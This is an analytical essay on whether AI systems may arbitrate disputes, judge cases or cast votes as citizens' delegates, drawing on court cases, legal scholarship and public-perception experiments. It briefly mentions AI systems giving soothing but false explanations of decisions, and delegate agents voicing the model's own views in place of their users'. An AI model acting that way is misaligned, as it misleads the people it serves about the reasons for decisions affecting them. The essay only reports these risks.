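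Neither England's Arbitration Act 1996 nor the United States' Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 expressly requires arbitrators to be human, though section 26(1) of the English Act makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it on his death. In *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration*, Broyde and Mei (2024) argue that the Federal Arbitration Act lets parties agree by contract to appoint an AI. Horton (2024), in the Cornell Law Review, argues against this kind of reading. He concludes from the Act's text, structure and history that it covers only adjudication by a "person". On his reading, federal law does not require courts to enforce an agreement to use AI arbitration, and each state can decide whether to allow it.

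An agreement that is valid in one country may also fail in another. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, most countries enforce each other's arbitration awards, but a court may refuse an award that offends its own country's public policy. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), New York lawyer Omer Er thinks a challenge on this ground is plausible if the parties did not know how much the AI had done. He wants disclosure rules that the parties cannot waive. Even someone who thinks consent is enough could accept this condition, since people cannot consent to an arrangement that nobody has described to them.

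### Two awards in court

In April 2025 a consumer named John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel an award in favour of Valve, which runs the computer game shop Steam. He alleged that a human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The case did not involve the Association's AI arbitrator, which had not yet launched.

LaPaglia had only circumstantial evidence that ChatGPT wrote the award. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* reports his claims that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT to write an article, that he wanted to finish the case before a planned trip, and that the award mentioned facts nobody had presented at the hearing. The website International Arbitration dates the last written argument to 23 December 2024 and the 29-page award to 7 January 2025. Even if ChatGPT wrote the award, the arbitrator might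 have decided the case first, as Colombia's Constitutional Court found the judge there had done.

The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without examining the allegation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the case raised no question of federal law, and the amount in dispute was below the $75,000 that would otherwise have let a federal court hear it. LaPaglia v. Valve therefore gives no guidance on when an arbitrator's use of AI invalidates an award.

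In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court went further, annulling an award in ARIHQ v. Santé Québec after finding that AI had invented every legal citation in it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment for AI-generated reasoning. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but held that they may not delegate the core of their decision to it. However, the case is little evidence about delegation alone, because an award with invented citations would hardly deserve to stand even if the arbitrator had made them up himself.

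The two cases also do not show whether consent is enough, because the complaint in each was that an arbitrator had used AI on his own initiative. Someone who thinks consent is enough could still object that the parties had chosen a particular person's judgment and were entitled to it. Someone who thinks only humans can adjudicate would object too. The two would disagree if both parties had knowingly agreed to accept an AI's decision and the loser then refused to pay.

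### The case for letting the parties choose

Broyde and Mei would hold the losing party to its agreement to use an AI arbitrator. They set aside whether an AI is a person or could be liable for its mistakes, because they think its power as an arbitrator would come from the contract. They argue that when "informed, reasonable, and sensible adults" choose an AI, other people should not forbid it on the grounds that it lacks empathy or might discriminate. Parties to an arbitration already accept less procedure than a court would give them, and may prefer their own standard of fairness.

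Their view fits what litigants can already give up. A builder with a good claim for $50,000 can drop it, or settle for $5,000 because he needs the money this week. Two sisters who both claim a painting under their mother's will can agree to toss a coin for it. It would be odd to let them use a coin but not an AI that has read the will.

Broyde and Mei's defence does not require the AI to decide as well as a human. It would still apply if two firms accepted a slightly worse decision to save three months. It also makes Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection weaker in arbitration than in court. If Tom had agreed in advance to accept a ruling based only on correlations and then objected to it, Chris could reply that Tom was breaking a promise.

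### The case against

In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, an article in the journal *Amicus Curiae*, Meliniotis (2026) argues that English courts should not enforce a fully autonomous AI's decision even if both parties agreed to it. He expects AI to become more accurate than many human decision-makers and does not base his case on its errors. He calls adjudication "a human practice of responsible judgment". He draws partly on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom and on Dworkin's view that a judge must be able to offer a decision, in good faith, as her best judgment of what justice requires.

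Meliniotis considers some parts of good judging optional. English law lets parties agree to an award without reasons, and he regards empathy and wisdom as virtues that a lawful arbitrator may lack. He identifies only two conditions that the parties cannot waive. A human being must own the result and answer for it, and a court must be able to supervise the process, so that the court enforces a legal decision rather than just ratifying an AI's output.

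The winner of an arbitration who goes to court asks the state to take the loser's money by force. Meliniotis thinks the state may therefore set conditions on what it enforces. This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, because refusing to enforce an AI's decision is different from forbidding people to use an AI arbitrator. The two firms could still consult the machine and pay the amount in its decision.

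The parties might try to avoid the problem by writing a contract that never mentions arbitration, in which they agree to pay whatever sum an AI sets. Businesses often agree to pay interest at a rate that depends on the Bank of England's base rate, and nobody thinks the Bank is judging their dispute. Meliniotis considers this the best argument for enforcement. He replies that the base rate is a fact which the contract then applies, whereas the AI would assess two rival cases and decide who was right. He would enforce a settlement that the parties signed after reading the AI's decision, but not a promise made beforehand to accept it.

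A settlement of that kind gives the loser a veto, because a firm that learns it has lost £200,000 has little reason to sign. In ordinary arbitration, the parties also commit themselves before they know the result, so the advance promise cannot be the problem with an AI clause. His objection has to rest on the two conditions. The second need not exclude an AI, because an AI that kept a full record and gave written reasons would leave a court more to supervise than a human arbitrator who gave no reasons. His objection therefore depends on the first condition, that a human being must answer for the decision.

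The coin has no such person behind it either. Meliniotis could say that the sisters stopped asking who was entitled to the painting and agreed on a way to allocate it. A court that held the loser to the toss would be enforcing that agreement, not interpreting their mother's will. But a court could treat an AI's decision the same way. Adjudication might then require human judgment, but people might still be free to do without adjudication. They would have a contract to accept the AI's answer, but that answer would not be an award and would not get the near-automatic enforcement that awards receive.

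English courts already give some force to an algorithm's decisions. Meliniotis reports that when a defendant in the online system for small money claims admits a debt and asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. Setting instalments is a much smaller matter than deciding who owes what. Still, if nobody needs to take responsibility for deciding that a man must pay £80 a month instead of £40, Meliniotis needs to explain why a building firm cannot agree to a larger decision that nobody takes responsibility for.

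Meliniotis is more worried by human arbitrators who rely on AI than by AI that works alone. He would let an arbitrator use it for clerical work, or at most to help express conclusions she had already reached. He thinks it should not summarise the submissions, identify the issues, weigh the evidence or write the substance of the reasons. The American Arbitration Association's system does all of these. Meliniotis fears that its human arbitrator will end up publishing an award she did not write, and that people who have accepted this arrangement will find it hard to explain why they still need her signature.

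He also doubts that asking the parties to check the AI's summaries will help much, since opponents rarely agree on how to describe a case. McCormack thinks this step is one of the system's main advantages. As chief justice, she often saw appeal rulings that ignored an issue one side had raised, whereas the AI revises its summary until the parties are satisfied. The check may well catch omissions that a busy judge would miss, but it does less to address Meliniotis's worry that the arbitrator first learns about the dispute in the AI's words.

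The Association's first users are also an easy case for letting parties waive a human judge. Builders and their clients are often companies, and it is hard to see how a company's dignity could require a judge who recognises it as an equal. Showing that two companies may waive a human judge would not show that a parent in a custody case may do the same.

### When the agreement is in the small print

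The Association's AI arbitrator does not take consumer disputes at present, and McCormack said that for now it takes a case only if both parties agree. But she also expected cases to arrive once businesses had written the system into their contracts, so the parties would have agreed to it before they had a dispute. Two construction firms with lawyers can judge what they are giving up by agreeing in advance. Most people, though, encounter arbitration as a clause in a contract for a phone or an online service, which they accept without reading. If the system were opened to consumer disputes, a customer whose washing machine flooded her kitchen might only then learn that she had agreed to take her complaint to an AI.

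Such a customer is not the informed adult whom Broyde and Mei describe. McCormack defends consumer arbitration in general by saying that people are more likely to get a hearing and an award there than in court, where those without a lawyer can easily get lost. The Association also requires businesses to submit their consumer clauses to it and meet its fairness standards. These may be good reasons to send consumer disputes to arbitration, but they concern results. They would apply just as well to a customer who had refused, so a defender of AI arbitration who uses them is no longer relying on consent.

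If each person has a right to a human decision-maker, a company should not be able to remove that right with a clause that hardly anyone reads. A legislature could let consumers choose an AI only after a dispute has begun, and require the company to offer a human arbitrator at the same price. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements for special restrictions. Horton's reading of the Act would matter a great deal, because a state law with this protection would be more likely to survive if the Act did not cover AI arbitrators.

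### Why a defendant's consent is not enough

McCormack would never use an AI arbitrator for criminal cases or for cases against the government, however good the system became. She wants those cases heard in public courtrooms, by judges the public has appointed or elected, because people need to see how the state uses its power. That is a reason for openness, which an AI might also provide if it heard cases in public and published its reasons.

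Arbitration suggests a better reason. When two firms sign an arbitration agreement, each gives up its claim to have a judge decide, and together they give the arbitrator the power to decide. A defendant who agreed to a trial by AI could give up his claim to a judge, but he could not give the AI or anyone else the power to imprison him for theft, because a court has that power whether he agrees or not. If it depended on his agreement, he could avoid trial by refusing. English courts once did require a defendant's consent to a jury trial for serious crimes, and they piled weights on those who refused until they agreed or died. Parliament abolished the practice in 1772.

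A law would therefore have to create an AI criminal court and give it its authority, perhaps through the consent of the electorate. The defendant's consent could at most remove his personal objection to being judged by a machine. Other people have an interest in the trial too. In American federal courts, a defendant who wants to give up a jury trial needs both the prosecution and the judge to agree.

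Even that limited consent would be hard to trust if the alternative were bad enough. A man in jail who could be tried by an AI next week or by a human judge in eight months might choose the AI only to get out sooner. A government would have to offer a human judge just as quickly before relying on such choices.

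## Experiments that change the judge and keep the decision

A criminal court doesn't need the defendant's consent, but it needs most people to accept its rulings. Researchers have tried to measure how far people would accept an AI judge. They give two groups the same account of a court case, including the same decision, and tell one group that a human made the decision and the other that an algorithm did. If people were assigned to the groups at random, any difference in how the groups rate the case must come from what they were told about the judge.

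### John Smith's camera, bail and sentence

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia report an experiment from September 2020. The 1,710 participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race and politics. Each read one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera because of a smudge on the lens, and the dispute goes to arbitration. In the second, police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail. In the third, he waved a gun at a bank teller, who died of a heart attack, and he has pleaded guilty to manslaughter, which carries a sentence of five to fifteen years. John always loses. He is denied the refund, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence.

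The stories also varied in how the judge reached the decision. In some, John had a hearing. If the judge was an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Some decisions were interpretable, meaning they followed a flowchart and anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. The others were too complex to describe in simple terms.

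Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and those who read about an algorithm gave ratings 0.466 lower on average. The averages for each story follow from the regression that Chen and colleagues published:

| Case | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 |

The gap looks slightly wider for the prison sentence than for the camera refund, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants also thought it fairer for an algorithm to sentence John to fifteen years than for a human arbitrator to refuse him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may trust private arbitration less than public courts, whether a human or an algorithm decides.

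They repeated the experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 people and only the bail story. This time the gap was 0.578.

### What a hearing and a clear explanation add

In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.287 and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.295. Both features raised ratings for the algorithm about as much as for the human judge, even though a machine may not understand what John says at a hearing.

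For the same reason, neither feature closes the gap when both courts have it. The gap was about 0.65 with a hearing in both courts and about 0.52 with a hearing in neither, a difference that could again be due to chance. An AI court catches up only when it offers something the human court doesn't. A hearing and an interpretable decision together add 0.582 to a court's fairness rating, almost exactly the size of the gap, so participants rated an algorithm that offered both as no less fair than a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting.

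Offsetting could matter in practice, because people make many decisions without a hearing and a machine could hold one cheaply. But it gives no reason to replace a human judge who already listens to the parties and explains her rulings well.

*Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) compared different kinds of reasons given for decisions by public authorities. Reasons tailored to the individual raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, which largely closed the gap between the two. Language models can easily write tailored reasons for every case, though, as Volokh accepts, these might not be the reasons behind the decision.

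### Whether the gap has changed

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 came before ChatGPT, and the participants read about a statistical program, not a system that could hold a conversation or write an opinion. More recent studies still mostly find a gap. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, showed 264 people a legal decision and varied its stated source. People who thought an AI had made the decision rated it less fair in its procedure and in how it treated those involved. When the stated source was a human working with an AI, the ratings were similar to those for a human alone.

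Chen, Stremitzer, Tobia and two other researchers followed up their earlier work in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). They asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration, and added a human judge who reviews an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. Participants still saw the algorithm alone as less fair than a human. Adding the reviewer removed the gap, even when she barely looked at the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

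Other research complicates both findings. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, participants considered judges who relied on their own expertise fairer and more legitimate than judges who used AI, so having a human in charge does not always remove the gap. Black participants gave higher ratings than white and Hispanic participants, which the researchers took as a sign of greater openness to AI in court. The literature survey *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a similar result from 2024, in which Americans generally preferred human judges but racial and ethnic minorities were more willing than others to approve of AI ones. If Black Americans are more open to AI in court, it is odd that a human reviewer does less to reassure Black liberals. Perhaps they suspect that the reviewer will approve a biased recommendation without noticing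 the bias.

At least one experiment points the other way. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports that 958 Dutch participants rated an automated process as more useful than human experts for important judicial decisions, such as whether to start a lawsuit. This is weaker counterevidence than it seems, because someone can find a machine useful and still think it unfair to be judged by one.

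People may also have no preference between human and AI reasoning when they do not know which they are reading. *A moral Turing test* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, describes experiments in which participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. They guessed right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and their ratings of how far they agreed showed no overall preference for either source. None of the justifications was a court ruling, but if the same holds for rulings, the gap comes from telling people who made the decision, and it would not appear among Volokh's panel of experts, who are not told.

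The gap has therefore lasted, at least when people know the judge is a machine. The newer studies asked different people different questions, so it is harder to tell whether the gap has shrunk.

### Ratings and beliefs about accuracy

Even when the decision is the same, participants may believe that one judge decides better than another. Someone who reads that John was refused bail cannot tell whether the refusal was correct. If she thinks that algorithms often make mistakes, she has a good reason to rate the algorithm lower, and her objection is about decision quality.

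Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing both decision-makers as highly competent. In the bail story, participants read that the judge or the algorithm could predict the relevant risks "to a very high degree of accuracy". The researchers then asked them how often they thought the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the facts and understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to speak. The assurance did not fully work, because participants still thought the algorithm was less accurate.

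The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap each belief explained. Accuracy accounted for 29.3% of it and thoroughness for 27.3%. Understanding John's perspective accounted for 12%, and his opportunity to speak accounted for only 2%. If these shares can be added, more than half of the gap came from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness, and about 29% came from something the questions did not cover. That remainder might include an objection to the algorithm's standing, but it might also include unfamiliarity or a fear of hacking.

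These percentages depend on the strong assumption that nothing else affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. Chen and colleagues adjusted for participants' trust in legal authorities, but a person who hates the idea of a robot judge might give it low marks on every question, including accuracy. Her dislike would then explain her low estimate of its accuracy, but the analysis would treat that estimate as the cause of her dislike. People also may not separate accuracy from fairness. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans about automated decisions in settings that ranged from mortgages to prison sentences. Participants preferred human decisions in three of the four settings, and they tended to describe unfair or manipulated outcomes as failures of accuracy.

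Stating the equal-quality assumption outright changes many people's answers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of 2,357 American adults, who rated a sample of 940 occupations twice. They first considered AI as it was, then imagined an AI that did the job better than people and for less money. The share of occupations in which the public supported automation rose from 30% to 58%. For clergy, childcare workers and therapists, the promise of better performance made no difference. Most of the resistance was therefore about quality, but some of it had the form of an objection to AI's standing to do the job.

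Another survey did specify equal accuracy, but it compared different kinds of AI. In *Position* (2026), 86.6% of participants could imagine situations where they would prefer an AI that reasoned like a thoughtful person to equally accurate systems that reasoned differently or hid their reasoning. This fits Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view that people want the right result for the right reasons. But the human-like AI also gave an accurate account of its reasoning, so some participants may have cared more about getting an explanation than about whether the AI reasoned like a person.

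Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a blog post that quotes researchers, reports that a majority of AI's opponents in representative American samples said they would keep their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial. We would expect this from people who care about standing, but the same general attitude covered art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Someone who objects equally to an AI judge and an AI painter is probably not thinking about what a defendant is owed.

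A sharper experiment could use the two courts described earlier. Participants would see that a human judge and an AI had each decided 940 of 1,000 cases correctly, answer questions to confirm that they believed it, and then choose a court. The researchers could raise the AI's score to 970 and then to 1,000, and record when, if ever, each person switched. They should also ask whether the AI had the right to decide, since a procedure can be fair even if the person running it has no authority.

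### Why courts need to be accepted

Courts rely on most people to obey them without being forced. If a court orders 1,000 people to pay their debts and 20 refuse, bailiffs can visit them all, but they cannot keep up with 400 refusals, and people who would have paid may start to wonder why they should. Chen and colleagues cite legal psychology research finding that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, and that litigants who feel fairly treated are more willing to accept the result. If people saw an AI court as less fair, enforcement could use up the money it saved on judges.

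A fairness rating is only indirect evidence of whether people would comply with an AI judge's decisions. The participants were reading about John Smith and didn't face a fine or prison themselves. A difference of half a point on a seven-point scale might mean that many more people would refuse to comply, or only that people would complain a little more. Researchers would learn more from a court that offered AI decisions in minor disputes and counted how many of the losing parties paid on time.

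### Why ratings cannot settle who may judge

Researchers often use this kind of experiment to detect prejudice. They send employers identical job applications under different names, and if applicants with one kind of name get fewer replies, they conclude that the employers are discriminating. Suppose that people in 1950 had read identical rulings and rated them half a point less fair when the judge was a woman. Courts could have learned something about public opinion from the result, but it would not have shown that women had no right to be judges. A judge's sex is irrelevant to that right, but an AI may differ from a human judge in a way that matters. To show that it does, a critic has to identify the difference and explain why it matters, which can't be done by measuring the gap in fairness ratings.

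People's acceptance of a way of judging also does little to show that it is justified. For centuries many Europeans accepted trial by ordeal, in which an accused man might carry a hot iron and a priest would later inspect the burn. Their acceptance helped the practice function, but the burn was still not a good reason to hang him.

The finding about human reviewers has the same implication. A judge who signs 1,000 machine-written drafts without reading them might seem as fair to the public as one who studies every file. Chen and colleagues use the term human-washing for the danger that a reviewer in name only could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. In their earlier article, they also acknowledged that designers might stage hearings that never affect the result or give soothing but false explanations. Each of these practices would raise perceived legitimacy without giving litigants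 anything they are owed.

An essay in The Nation (2026) criticizes robot judges as an attempt to make people feel they have had justice, and argues that the feeling will not last because the machines compute and do not deliberate. That prediction may be wrong, given how easily a token human reviewer reassured people, but even a lasting feeling of justice would not mean that anyone had listened to them.

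Public attitudes might still bear on legitimacy in a more limited way. On Estlund's account, authority needs a justification that every qualified point of view can accept. A survey could help find objections that reasonable people hold, but someone would then have to judge whether the objections themselves are reasonable, and counting how many people hold them would not settle that. People's ratings of a stranger's case are not consent either, because a participant who rates John's judge five out of seven does not give anything up.

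A legislature could ban AI judges because the public dislikes them, and the ban would bind the courts even if nobody had a good argument for it.

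## Giving your own vote to an AI delegate

An AI delegate would have much less power than an AI judge. A judge decides other people's cases, while a delegate only casts or proposes votes for one person, usually based on a model of that person's views. Every citizen would still have one vote, and only those who wanted a delegate would use one. If two firms may agree to let an AI settle their dispute, it seems that a citizen may let an AI fill in her ballot. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why a citizen may not hand over her own vote.

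### A bot for every citizen

In a 2018 TED talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed replacing politicians with a personal AI representative for every citizen, an idea he calls augmented democracy. As Lechterman (2023) describes it in *The Philosophical Challenges of Augmenting Democracy with AI*, citizens would provide the data to train their representatives, which would negotiate with one another to write legislation.

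An AI delegate is appealing because parties offer their policies in bundles. Someone who likes one party's plan for schools and another's plan for taxes has to choose between the parties, because few people have time to vote on every proposal separately. A delegate could vote on each proposal on that person's behalf.

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) describes a simpler model in which the delegates vote on bills. The owner would decide how much freedom to give her delegate and could take over on any question she cared about. Lavi sees this as a way to return to direct democracy, which is impractical in a large society because nobody can keep up with every law.

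Lavi compares employing a delegate to hiring a lawyer, who works for a client but knows things the client does not. A good lawyer may persuade a client to settle when the client would otherwise have gone to court. Similarly, a delegate that uses expert knowledge will sometimes vote against its owner's views, but it has to copy her mistakes if it is to vote as she would have.

### Predicting what Brazilians would choose

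*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, includes an experiment that Gudiño-Rosero published in 2024 with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose between two policies at a time from the candidates' programmes, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising more state companies. They made 8,719 choices among 67 policies.

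The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with short profiles of each person's politics, age, education, sex and location. They then gave the models the profiles of the other half and asked which of two policies each person had chosen. The best model, Meta's LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

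They also tested a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always choose the policies of the candidate who shares their politics. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's policies and one from outside his programme, the rule predicted their choice correctly 71% of the time, and every model did so at least 80% of the time. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule could not make a prediction, but the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

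A delegate that is 77% accurate would cast 23 wrong votes in every 100. But the models in the experiment are several generations old, and they had only a few facts about each person. More information helps. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. People do not always give the same answer twice, so even a very good delegate could not match every answer its owner might give.

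Errors in predicting individuals' choices can also cancel out in a total. The real choices of 5% of the Brazilian volunteers predicted the whole group's ranking of the policies poorly, with an R² (a measure of fit) of about 30%. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised the R² to about 75%. If only the result mattered, a government with a good enough model could poll a few thousand people and use the model to predict everyone else's votes instead of holding an election.

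However, all six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Gudiño-Rosero therefore argues that we should ask whom a delegate is accurate for, as well as how accurate it is.

### Agents that speak for absent people

An AI delegate might also take part in the discussion before a vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she sets, it joins discussions its notes seem to cover and writes the opinion it predicts she would hold. Agents can also propose a statement for the whole group to adopt. Each agent ranks the proposals, and the site uses the rankings to compare them in pairs and pick a winner. The user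 can change anything her agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result.

By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were to one another, but they do not report how often the opinions matched what the users would have said. On their scale, where 1 means practically the same, opinions that agents wrote alone averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with the same phrase. Longer notes on the user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

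This suggests that the agents were partly expressing the language model's usual views on a topic instead of their users'. The evidence is limited because only 33 of the opinions came after an interview, and people who sit for interviews may have more varied opinions anyway.

Users rarely checked the opinions their agents submitted. Of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. Correcting an agent's notes changes only its future opinions, so the user has to find and fix the old ones herself, which takes more work the more opinions the agent has submitted.

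### A delegate that never gets you wrong

Suppose engineers solve all these problems, and a voter called Anna has a delegate that always votes as she would have. If everyone had such a delegate, each bill would pass or fail just as it would if all the citizens voted themselves. Someone who cares only about results would have no reason to object and a good reason to welcome the hours saved.

But an accurate prediction of Anna's vote is not yet a vote by Anna. If she stayed at home on election day and had never asked for a delegate, officials who added her predicted vote to the count would be right about her views, but she would not have voted. At the very least, she has to authorise the delegate. Even that may not be enough. Few people would count her delegate's votes after her death, even if she had asked for this and the delegate could tell exactly what she would have thought of the 2070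 budget. (An instrumentalist can explain this case by saying that the budget no longer affects her.)

The phrase "as she would have voted" is also unclear, because Anna might vote one way after seeing a headline and another after reading the bill. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) suggest that delegates for investors could eventually vote as their owners would if they had much more time and knowledge. Such a delegate might cast votes that the real Anna would reject, and those votes would be hard to check against anything she had done. To keep the case simple, suppose her delegate copies the vote she would have cast after giving the bill her usual amount of attention.

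### Judging a question and reporting a preference

According to Lechterman, many political philosophers think that the point of taking part in politics is to give a considered judgment about justice and the common good. On this view, a delegate can predict the judgment Anna would make, but if she never considers the bill, she has made no judgment to count. Ebrahimi Afrouzi made a similar objection to a machine that forecasts what a judge will write.

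The objection is convincing when applied to a jury. Suppose a machine could predict how each of twelve jurors would vote after hearing the evidence. A court that sent them home and convicted the defendant based on the prediction would reach the same verdict as the jury, but most of us would say that no jury had tried him.

Elections demand less of people than juries do. Jurors have to hear the evidence, but a vote is valid even if the voter chose the candidate for the colour of his tie. Judgment therefore cannot be a condition of voting. It might still be the purpose of elections. If so, a few careless voters would do little harm, but an election in which nobody used judgment would be pointless.

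It matters a great deal whether a delegate predicts a person's vote from views she has expressed or from the kind of person she is. Suppose Anna has told her delegate that she would pay higher taxes to keep rural buses running, and it votes for a bill that raises taxes to do this. The delegate has applied a judgment that she made. Another delegate might know only that she is a 52-year-old nurse in a small town, and that such people usually support rural buses. It would cast the same vote, but Anna might never have thought about buses. The models in the Brazilian experiment made their predictions in this second way.

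The objection from judgment is strong against a delegate that votes based on a profile of Anna. It is weaker against one that follows her instructions, but eventually a bill will come up that they don't cover. If that bill cuts bus routes to pay for a clinic, someone has to decide which matters more. The delegate may correctly predict that Anna would choose the clinic, but she has not yet compared the two.

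### Minds that would have changed

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, also ask what we would lose by using a delegate that worked well. They concede that delegates could represent people more faithfully than politicians do. Their main worry is that a delegate treats people's political views as fixed, when people change those views by meeting others who disagree.

Even a perfect delegate may not avoid this problem by predicting how a voter's mind would change, because the change may not happen if everyone has a delegate. Suppose Anna opposes a wind farm near her town. If nobody had delegates, she would go to a public meeting, hear a farmer explain that the rent would save his farm, and vote for the wind farm. If everyone had a delegate, nobody would hold the meeting, and Anna would still oppose it on the day of the vote.

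By leaving her vote to a delegate, Anna misses the discussions that would have led her to support the wind farm. Her delegate could vote for it anyway, as she would have done in a world without delegates, but that would go against the view she actually holds. It could instead vote against the wind farm, but the result might then differ from the one citizens would have reached by talking to each other. After ten years of such votes, Anna could be quite a different person from the one she would have become by taking part in politics, and it is unclear which of the two the delegate should represent.

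To vote for the wind farm, the delegate would also have to model people other than Anna, because it would need to predict who would have come to the meeting, what they would have said and how she would have responded. It would have to make these predictions for every citizen and every bill.

Part of Lazar and Manuali's argument is about decision quality, since delegates might produce worse laws than citizens who talk to each other. They also think that changing your mind by listening to someone is valuable in itself, and that nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to an AI. Gudiño-Rosero worries that people who trust their delegates may stop trying to understand what they are voting for, which he calls political deskilling.

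A defender of delegates can reply that Anna probably would not have gone to the meeting. Most people vote on little information and seldom discuss politics with opponents, so delegates would often replace very little deliberation. The delegate could tell her about the meeting and wait for her to attend before it voted. This reply is fair for the many bills Anna would have ignored, but delegates might lead people to ignore the few they would otherwise have argued about.

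Lazar and Manuali also doubt that the losing side would accept the result. This concern is serious when a language model writes a compromise by a process nobody can reproduce, but less so when each delegate casts one vote and officials count the votes as in any election.

### A vote held for other people

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a vote is power over other people, so the voter holds it in trust for them and must use it according to her best opinion of the public good. He said it had no more to do with her personal wishes than a juror's verdict has. He therefore rejected the view that a vote is the voter's property, like a coat, which she could give to whomever she likes. He also opposed the secret ballot in most elections, because he thought voters should answer to the public for how they vote.

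On Mill's view, Anna's consent to having a delegate is not enough. But trustees often get help from others. English law lets them hire a manager for a trust's investments if they keep the arrangement under review, although they generally may not let someone else decide who receives the money. By analogy, Anna might let a delegate study bills for her, as long as she checked its work and made the important decisions herself.

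Mill's view also implies that a perfectly accurate delegate can still vote badly. Fulay and colleagues imagine an investor who supports climate measures except in the industry where he works. A delegate that copied him exactly would make the same exception. If Anna would have voted to protect her own job at everyone else's expense, her delegate will do the same, and Mill would condemn that vote whether she or the delegate cast it.

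Voting in person at least gives Anna a chance to reconsider. A perfect delegate would still vote as she would have, because it would predict whether her conscience would change her mind at the last minute. People who think the trust requires only the right vote should therefore accept a perfect delegate whenever Anna would have voted well, but those who think it requires her to consider the people affected will say that she has neglected them, however the delegate votes.

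### A will that nobody else can exercise

Jean-Jacques Rousseau rejected representation. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that power can be transferred but will cannot. He said the English were free only while electing members of Parliament and became slaves as soon as the election was over.

Rousseau objected to representatives partly because a representative has a will of his own, which may differ from the people's. Anna's delegate avoids this problem because we have assumed it always votes as she would. But Rousseau also said that a sovereign can will today what another man wills, but cannot promise to will whatever that man wills tomorrow. Anna's vote expresses her will if she reads how her delegate proposes to vote and agrees. But if she tells it in January to handle every bill until December, she can't yet have a will about bills nobody has written.

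This is the clearest reason to think that approving a vote differs from delegating it. It is also a reason to reject parliaments, as Rousseau realised. He allowed agents to prepare laws for the people, but held that a law the people had not ratified in person was not a law. Someone who accepts laws made by a parliament cannot consistently use his argument to reject laws made by delegates.

### Parties, proxies and members of parliament

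Defenders of AI delegates can point out that people already leave most political decisions to others. Many voters know little about the candidates and follow a party label. In Australian Senate elections from 1984 until 2016, a voter could write a single "1" beside a party, and her vote then followed an order of preference that the party had registered for every candidate on the ballot. Most voters did. An AI that knew a voter's views would probably have ranked the candidates closer to her own preferences than the party did.

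Some countries also let one person vote for another. A British voter who will be away on election day can appoint a proxy, and a Dutch voter can authorise another voter to cast a ballot for her. Because the ballot is secret, she cannot be sure that her proxy followed her instructions, but an AI delegate could at least show her a record of how it voted.

Elected representatives already make nearly all political decisions. A citizen may vote once every four or five years and have no direct say on the hundreds of bills in between. An AI delegate that votes on each bill as she would gives her more influence.

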